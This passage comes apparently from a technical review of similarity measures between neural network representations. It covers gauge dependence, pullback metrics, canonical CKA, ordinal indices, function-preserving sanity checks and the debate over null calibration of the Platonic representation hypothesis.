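Searching over transformations can only raise the similarity score, so unrelated networks will also look more similar. Accidental matches become more likely as the search covers more transformations. The search also gets harder in higher dimensions, since a rotation in ten dimensions has 45 independent angles.

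Both derivations assume that the transformation makes no difference to the task. Rotating a digit can change its label, so aligning two digit classifiers over all rotations could match a 6 in one network with a 9 in the other.

### Measuring distances along the inputs

The RSM records how far apart two representations are in activation space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, instead compare how far a representation moves when the input changes slightly. They treat the inputs as a manifold, a smooth space such as a circle or a curved surface that a few coordinates can describe. Let $J(p)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to those coordinates at the input $p$. The pullback metric is

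$$G(p)=J(p)^\top J(p),$$

and a small step $v$ in the inputs moves the representation by a distance $\sqrt{v^\top G(p)\,v}$. Rolling up a flat sheet doesn't change its pullback metric, although it brings distant points of the sheet close together in the surrounding space.

Metric similarity analysis (MSA) compares the matrices $G$ and $G'$ of two networks at each input. It finds the largest and smallest values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_m$, of the ratio $v^\top Gv/v^\top G'v$ over all directions $v$. It then averages the distance $1-\sqrt{\lambda_m/\lambda_1}$ over the inputs.

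Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on small classifiers that started from either small or large random weights. Networks with small initial weights learn features of the task, while those with large ones stay close to their random starting point. The two kinds of network were nearly identical by Procrustes distance, but under MSA they were much less similar than networks of the same kind that differed only in their random seed.

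On our test rings, the pullback metric doesn't depend on the gauge. The curve of representations consists of quarter-circle arcs, and moving the input by a given small angle always moves the representation the same distance. The corners change the straight-line distances through activation space but not the distances along the curve.

This result also holds for the higher-dimensional networks whose neurons come in opposite pairs. Almost every input activates exactly one neuron from each pair, so the Jacobian $J$ with respect to the input coordinates satisfies $J^\top J=U^\top U=I$ in every gauge.

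For other codes the gauge can still matter. A gauge transformation gives $gx$ the local stretching that the network had at $x$, so the pullback metric stays the same only if that stretching respects the symmetry. In the ring of sixteen neurons with receptive fields 45 degrees wide, the representation moves 3.6 to 5.0 units per radian, depending on where the input lies relative to the preferred directions. MSA compares the networks input by input, so its result can change when a gauge transformation shifts this pattern to other inputs.

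MSA would not detect the difference in this ring for another reason. A circle has only one direction of movement, so $\lambda_1=\lambda_m$ and the distance is 0 for any two codes whose representations keep changing as the input changes. More generally, MSA is unaffected by stretching that is equal in all directions, even if the amount varies from input to input. Other distances between $G$ and $G'$ avoid this but lose other properties, such as invariance to the overall scale of the activations.

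Even the complete pullback metric can miss large functional differences. The code

$$h(\psi)=\tfrac12(\cos2\psi,\ \sin2\psi)$$

also moves one unit per radian everywhere, so it has the same pullback metric as the test rings. But it gives opposite winds the same representation, and no readout could tell a north wind from a south wind.

A change of basis $D$ inside the network also remains a problem, because it turns $J^\top J$ into $J^\top D^\top DJ$. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that rotating activation space doesn't change MSA, but this result doesn't extend to every invertible $D$.

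The method also needs far more information than CKA does. It requires the function that maps inputs to activations, which an experimenter would have to estimate from densely sampled recordings. It also requires a good description of the input manifold, which rarely exists for natural images, though researchers can apply MSA to low-dimensional slices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that pullback metrics could address the stimulus gauge, but only with complete knowledge of the stimulus distribution.

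### Comparing what the networks compute

A more radical fix is to stop comparing hidden activations. Near almost every input, a ReLU network computes a function of the form $y=Jx+c$, because small changes in the input don't change which neurons are active. Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Armenta arranges these quantities in a knowledge matrix,

$$M(x)=\bigl[\,J\,\mathrm{diag}(x)\ \big|\ c\,\bigr],$$

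with one row per output, one column per input coordinate and a final column for the constant terms. Each row sums to the corresponding output. The matrix therefore contains the network's answer together with the contribution of each input coordinate.

Two networks that compute the same function around $x$ have the same knowledge matrix at $x$, as long as no neuron in either is exactly on the boundary between active and inactive. This holds for every change of basis that preserves the function, and for networks with different architectures. Armenta used knowledge matrices to compare ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet without aligning them.

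The test rings also have identical knowledge matrices. Each network returns its input, so $J=I$ and $c=0$ at every offset. But in general, a gauge transformation with a matching readout turns the network's function $F(x)$ into $gF(g^{-1}x)$, which is the same function only if $F(gx)=gF(x)$ for every input $x$. A network that makes more mistakes on left arrows than on right arrows has a different knowledge matrix after the swap, even though its average accuracy is the same.

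Knowledge matrices have this invariance because they leave out the hidden code. Comparing them can show whether two networks compute the same thing, but not how they compute it. For example, the matrices would not show that one network uses an axis-aligned code and the other a mixed one, or that the networks have different numbers of layers.

The matrices are also large, with about 150 million entries per image for a classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Invariance doesn't guarantee usefulness either. When Armenta tried to detect adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a classifier), the ordinary activations of the last hidden layer did better than the matrices with five of six detectors.

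### Canonical matrices

Between these extremes lies the idea of keeping the hidden code but choosing one standard version of it. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, provide the groundwork for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Write $v_j$ for the activations of neuron $j$ over all the probes. The RSM is then a sum with one term per neuron,

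$$H^\top H=\sum_j v_jv_j^\top .$$

Theiss and colleagues show that a broad class of function-preserving changes to the weights affects the activations only through three operations and their inverses. These operations multiply a neuron's activations by a constant, duplicate a neuron and divide its outgoing weights among the copies, or add neurons whose effects on the output cancel.

Duplicating neurons can lower CKA considerably without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Replacing one neuron with three copies of itself gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.89, and the score approaches 0.71 as the number of copies grows.

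Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this analysis to define canonical versions of RSA and CKA. They first reduce a layer to the smallest set of $m$ neurons that produces the same function. The simpler version of the canonical RSM then gives every remaining neuron an equal weight:

$$R_{\mathrm{ax}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\|v_j\|^2}.$$

Rescaling a neuron has no effect because each term is divided by the neuron's squared length, and duplicates count only once. The drawback is that a neuron with little effect on the output counts as much as one with a large effect.

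The alternative version keeps a measure of each neuron's importance. It multiplies neuron $j$'s term $v_jv_j^\top$ by the $\gamma$ that minimizes

$$\gamma s_j+\frac{\|a_j\|^2}{\gamma},$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's outgoing weight vector and $s_j$ is the squared size of either its activations or its incoming weights and bias. The minimum is at $\gamma=\|a_j\|/\sqrt{s_j}$. Rescaling the neuron's activations by $c$ divides this weight by $c^2$ and multiplies $v_jv_j^\top$ by $c^2$, so the product doesn't change. However, the result depends on the coordinates in which the researcher measures the weights.

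Yamins and Nayebi prove that if exact linear maps relate two networks both before and after the nonlinearity, the networks' canonical tables agree once both layers are written in common coordinates. The theorem assumes that the reduced layers contain no redundant neurons and that the function determines the layers' neurons up to order and scale.

The test rings break the last assumption. A ReLU can be written as

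$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z .$$

Neurons 1 and 3 receive $z$ and $-z$, so their $|z|$ terms are equal and their opposite outgoing weights cancel them in the output. The same happens for neurons 2 and 4. Only the linear terms remain, and they add up to the input $x$ at every offset. By a criterion Theiss and colleagues prove, all these rings therefore belong to a single family of equivalent networks, and none of their neurons is in the family's "essential" part, whose nonlinear contribution to the output doesn't cancel.

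A canonical RSM built from the essential part would therefore be empty for the rings. We could instead apply the equal-weight formula to all four neurons, but they have equal activity on densely spaced probes, so the formula only divides the RSM by a constant and leaves the gauge dependence unchanged. Choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights or activations doesn't help either, because neither sum depends on the offset.

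### Comparing only the order of distances

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) discards the sizes of the distances and keeps their order. Its triplet similarity index (TSI) is the fraction of triplets for which two networks agree on whether input A is closer to B than to C. A related index, QSI, compares the distance between A and B with the distance between C and D. Unrelated representations score about one half if ties are rare, whatever the number of neurons or inputs.

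This makes the scores robust to outliers. Moving one of 10,000 representations arbitrarily far away changes the TSI by at most 0.0003, but can bring CKA close to 0. Moving a tenth of them can still change the TSI by up to 0.27.

The order of distances is often less sensitive to the gauge than the distances themselves. On the four compass points, the rings with offsets of 22.5 and 45 degrees have a TSI of 1 with each other, because in both, each probe is closer to its neighbours than to the one opposite. But at an offset of 0 all the distances are equal, and the TSI with either of the other rings drops to $1/3$.

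With more probes, the order of the distances can change without any ties. At an offset of 0, the representations of winds at 45 and 135 degrees are closer together than those of winds at 0 and 90 degrees. At an offset of 45 degrees, they are farther apart than those of winds at 0 and 90 degrees.

Ordinal measures are unchanged by rotations, shifts and uniform scaling, but some other changes of basis can alter them. In the earlier two-neuron example, $a$ is closer to $c$ than to $b$, but rescaling the first neuron by ten reverses that order.

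### Combining fixes

We can remove both kinds of gauge freedom by combining two of these fixes. A stimulus gauge transformation doesn't change $\Sigma$, because the layer produces the same vectors with the same frequencies. We can therefore whiten both layers, or use CCA, and then search for the best alignment over the known symmetry. The test rings would then score 1, as would any copies that differ by an invertible change of basis.

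The combined measure has the costs of both parts.

In the table, "change of basis" means one that isn't a rotation or reflection, since the ordinary RSM already ignores those.

| Fix | Change of basis | Stimulus gauge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening or CCA | Removed | Remains | Ignores the strength of each pattern; needs many probes |
| Regressing out input similarity | Remains | Remains | Can remove what the networks share |
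| Averaging over the symmetry | Remains | Removed | Needs a known symmetry; hides differences such as the number of neurons |
| Aligning over the symmetry | Remains | Removed | Needs a known symmetry; raises chance scores |
| Pullback metrics | Remains | Removed only if local stretching respects the symmetry | Need the encoding function and the input manifold; miss distant inputs with the same representation |
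| Knowledge matrices | Removed | Removed if the output respects the symmetry exactly | Leave out the hidden code |
| Canonical RSM or CKA | Removed for ReLU layers, along with duplicated neurons | Remains | Needs the weights and a unique smallest layer |
| Ordinal similarity | Remains | Often smaller, but remains | Ignores the sizes of distances |

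## Which checks should a comparison pass before it is believed?

None of the fixes easily removes every dependence, so most researchers will go on using ordinary CKA or RSA. They can still check how far to trust a particular score. A CKA of 0.7, for example, means little until it is compared with the scores for networks with the same function and for unrelated networks.

### Changing the network without changing its function

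The most direct check is to change a network in a way that provably preserves its output, confirm that the outputs are the same, and record how far the similarity score moves. A difference between two networks that is no larger than this movement is no evidence that they compute different things. For example, some of Armenta's rescaled networks had a CKA of about 0.90 with the original, so a CKA of 0.93 between two separately trained networks wouldn't suggest any difference in function.

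*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) sets out the same check as a fixed procedure for a different measurement. Engineers often judge which parts of a network matter by the size of a gradient, which is how sharply the loss responds to small changes in some weights. In a transformer, an attention head uses the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to select which tokens to draw information from. Multiplying the query matrix by $c$ and dividing the key matrix by $c$ leaves the product unchanged but divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$.

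Suppose both gradients of one head have length 1 and both gradients of another have length 2. Their combined lengths are 1.41 and 2.83, so the second head seems more important. With $c=3$, the first head's gradients have lengths 1/3 and 3, which combine to 3.02, so it now ranks higher.

In Kim's procedure, the researcher first checks that the outputs agree. If they differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because the researcher can't attribute later differences to the change of coordinates. Otherwise, the researcher compares the scores, then the decisions based on them, and then repeats the comparison with a proposed remedy.

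In 66 audits of single attention layers in language classifiers, the rescaling replaced two of the three top-ranked heads in the median case, although no predicted label changed. Kim also removed the lowest-ranked 15% of all heads in 14 audits. In the most extreme audit, the original network and its rescaled copy gave identical predictions before pruning, and 18 of the 22 heads removed from each were the same. After pruning, accuracy was 50.9%, about chance, for the original and 94.8% for the copy. Rescaling each pair of matrices to equal size beforehand made both versions lose the same heads in every audit. Kim notes that this makes the choice of heads consistent, but not necessarily good.

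The floor depends on how large a change the researcher tries. Kim proves that rescaling heads independently can produce any ranking, and a wide enough rescaling of neurons can bring CKA close to 0. A worst-case floor would therefore rule out every conclusion, so the changes should be about as large as those found between real networks. As a rough guide to their size, Kim found that the factors needed to balance the paired matrices in eight public models lay between 0.84 and 1.08. For a wide layer of uncorrelated neurons, random factors in this range would lower CKA only to about 0.99. However, Kim's factors apply to whole heads in a transformer, and neurons in other networks may vary more.

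A difference larger than the floor could still come from a function-preserving change that the researcher didn't try, such as duplicated neurons or a different stimulus gauge, so it doesn't prove that the functions differ.

### When the function is only roughly preserved

The check is less conclusive if the outputs change. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies it to metrics meant to estimate, from the weights alone, how well a network has been trained. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $b$ and dividing the next layer's by $b$ leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but it can make several of these metrics arbitrarily large or small.

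The best-known metric, $\alpha$, passes this exact test. It is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, so multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number doesn't change it. Values between 2 and 6 are supposed to indicate a well-trained layer.

Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore tried a rougher change. They reset one layer to its values before training in 100 small networks trained on handwritten digits. Resetting the fourth of six layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points and left about 97% of the predictions unchanged, but $\alpha$ often moved far outside the recommended range.

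This is weaker evidence than an exact test would give, because the output probabilities changed noticeably. Their average Jensen–Shannon distance from the original was 0.31, compared with 0.71 when the layer got fresh random weights. A metric that measures how well a layer is trained should arguably also change when someone undoes that training. Two other results are harder to dismiss. Some networks whose accuracy collapsed after a layer got fresh random weights still had an $\alpha$ of around 5, and networks trained with $\alpha$ held between 18 and 20 were about as accurate as those with it held between 2 and 6.

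### Sweeping over a suspected symmetry

For a stimulus gauge, the researcher transforms the inputs instead of the weights. For example, to sweep over rotations, they could rotate all the probe images in 5-degree steps through a full circle and recompute the RSM at each step. They should then report the range of the entries that matter and the lowest CKA between any two of the RSMs.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth summarise a sweep by the range of the cosine for one pair of inputs. The range depends on the pair, so they usually measured it for inputs half a tuning width apart, where it is largest. In the four-neuron ring, such inputs are at right angles. Someone who doesn't know the tuning widths would have to try several spacings.

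The ring's CKA with its own rotated versions falls as low as 0.82 on the four compass points. A CKA of 0.9 between the ring and another network on these probes is therefore within the range that the gauge alone can produce.

That reasoning requires evidence that the symmetry doesn't matter to the function. Without it, as with the three pretrained vision models, a sweep shows only that the RSM depends on the angle. The variation could reflect a real functional difference, so it can't serve as a floor.

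Testing the model on rotated images can help settle whether the angle is a gauge variable for it. If a classifier recognises upright photographs better than tilted ones, the angle is not one, regardless of how much the RSM varies.

### Retraining from different seeds

Rescaling and sweeping test only changes that the researcher has thought of. Training the same network again from different random weights, or seeds, can also expose a gauge that nobody suspected, because whatever training leaves undetermined can vary from seed to seed. One extra seed is rarely enough, though. Four-neuron rings with random offsets have an average CKA of about 0.96 with one another on the compass points, so a researcher who compared one typical pair would see little sign that some pairs score 0.82.

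In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest, until the layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to judge the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%. PWCCA in the table is a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

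| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the seed threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA drops so late because it squares the variances of the components, which makes the largest ones dominate. If one component has a variance of 100 and fifty others have a variance of 1 each, deleting the fifty removes a third of the total variance, but the CKA with the original is still 0.998.

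PWCCA has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to the random seed. It placed the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their seed further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. If the distance between seeds were the threshold for a meaningful difference, large differences between layers would fall below it.

Networks trained from different seeds also differ in function, so the distance between them is not strictly a floor. Ding and colleagues examined 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A distance below the seed threshold therefore shows that two networks differ no more than retrained copies do, but they may still behave very differently.

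### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

A comparison also needs a reference at the low end of the scale, which two standard controls provide. One compares a trained network with an untrained network of the same design. The untrained network has learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from the inputs and the architecture. The other shuffles the inputs of one network, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a teapot. The similarity that remains is the chance level.

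Armenta ran both controls for three image classifiers. The table lists their scores beside those for the rescaled copies and for pairs of different architectures. Bures similarity measures how well two sets of representations agree after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Comparison | Debiased CKA | Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Network and its rescaled copies | 0.90–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |
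| Two different architectures | 0.36–0.54 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Trained and untrained network | 0.01–0.06 | 0.38 for GoogLeNet |
| Shuffled input pairs | below 0.001 | 0.26–0.29 |

Debiased CKA has a chance level of practically zero, and RSA and distance correlation also came close to 0 on shuffled pairs. Bures similarity did not, so its values are easy to misread. Its lowest score for two architectures, 0.48, is only about a quarter of the way from a chance level of 0.29 to a perfect match at 1.

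Bures similarity has a higher chance level than CKA because a rotation can always partly fit unrelated data, and the score adds up many small accidental agreements. CKA squares these agreements before adding them, which makes most of them negligible.

Armenta's controls used 2,048 inputs, while the main comparisons used 25,000. For centered representations, the chance level of Bures similarity should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, so it might be nearer 0.08 in the main comparisons. The scores between architectures would then be more informative than they appear from the controls. Controls are most useful when they use the same number of inputs as the comparison.

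### Benchmarks with a known answer

The controls test a single comparison. To test the measure itself, researchers need cases where they already know which networks are similar. Ding and colleagues proposed judging a measure by whether it responds to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity).

To measure this, they collected representations that varied in some respect and used the most accurate one as a reference. They then correlated each representation's distance from the reference with the difference in accuracy between the two. The table shows some of the rank correlations for language models.

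| What varied | How they measured function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Probe accuracy on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and seed | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on the sentences that defeat a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

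All three measures do well when the differences are as large as those between layers. In the last row, they barely predict which models will fail. Procrustes distance is never much worse than the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for better ones.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. One of its six tests checks whether networks with similar representations have similar accuracy, and another checks whether they make similar individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained on different data: with some labels randomised, with artificial clues that gave away the label, or with different amounts of random alteration to the inputs. A good measure should rate networks within a group as more similar than networks from different groups. The remaining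 test checks that the measure rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used measure that compares lists of nearest neighbours, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance was in the top half in all three domains.

Results also varied between tests. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at telling apart image networks that had relied on different artificial clues, but only 0.38 for BERT, where the best measure reached 0.64. In the paper's three detailed examples, one from each domain, no measure had a correlation above 0.42 with differences in accuracy.

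The correct answers in these tests are partly assumed. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour may still work differently inside, and a difference in gauge is one way this can happen. A gauge-dependent measure scores lower only if the gauge varies enough between seeds to make the groups harder to tell apart. None of the six tests applies a function-preserving change, so a high rank in ReSi doesn't replace a check that does.

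### How a check changed a conclusion

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared vision models' representations of images with language models' representations of those images' captions, and found that the similarity rose with the capability of the language model.

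More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties can raise the score even if the models' representations haven't converged. Extra width increases the finite-sample bias of ordinary CKA. Extra depth adds comparisons, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of an accidentally high score.

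*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects by null calibration, which builds the shuffled-pair control into the score. The procedure shuffles the captions relative to the images many times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle applies to all layers at once. The threshold $\tau$ is a value that scores exceed only about 5% of the time when the images and captions are unrelated, and the calibrated score is

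$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

The re-test covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. This suggests that the models place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances.

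The paper therefore replaces the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. However, the trend in CKA became much weaker but did not vanish, since a correlation of 0.45 is still well above 0.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. They start from the average CKA of two layers on $m$ shuffled inputs, which is

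$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{m-1},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. The chance level therefore differs from layer to layer. For the neighbour score it is the same for every pair of layers, about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

The difference matters when researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers. Suppose the two best-matching layers each have 20 effective dimensions, and their CKA is 0.50. The chance level for this pair is 0.02, so calibrating it alone would give about 0.49. But if both models also have a layer with 400 effective dimensions, shuffling produces scores of about 0.39 for that pair. The calibrated maximum is then only about 0.18, because the threshold comes from the 400-dimensional pair instead of the best-matching one. If effective dimension grows with model size, the calibrated score can fall as models get larger,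 even while the best match improves.

Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 language models. Their measure of the trend in CKA with model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, and they could predict the drop from each model's features separately. When they instead calibrated CKA at fixed middle or final layers and prepared the features as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

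Despite this objection, null calibration is still valid for its intended purpose, which is testing whether the best match is better than chance. It is less suitable for comparing match strength across models whose chance levels differ. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its average on shuffled pairs is 0 for every pair of layers.

Even the surviving result depends on the size of the test set. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, in which the neighbour score collapsed on much larger sets unless the number of neighbours grew in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of about a thousand inputs, but only the closest 0.001% of a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale, because the models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set.

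Null calibration sets chance-level similarity to 0, but it doesn't establish what a score below 1 means. Two networks that differ only in their gauge may score far above chance but still below 1.

### Repeating the comparison on other inputs

A comparison can also pass every check on one dataset and come out differently on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues compute the similarity of every pair of vision models on one dataset, do the same on another, and correlate the two lists. A correlation near 1 means the pairs most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other. They conclude that this consistency depends mainly on the models' training objective, the task they learned to perform.

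The four-neuron rings show how such a list can change even when every network performs perfectly. We can compare three rings, with offsets of 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees, first on the four compass points and then on the four diagonal directions.

| Offsets of the two rings | CKA on the compass points | CKA on the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 22.5° and 45° | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0° and 45° | 0.82 | 0.82 |

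The correlation between the two columns is about 0.71. With probes at the compass points, the ring at 22.5 degrees is most similar to the ring at 45 degrees, but with probes on the diagonals it is most similar to the ring at 0. With probes spread densely around the circle, the ring at 22.5 degrees is equally similar to both.
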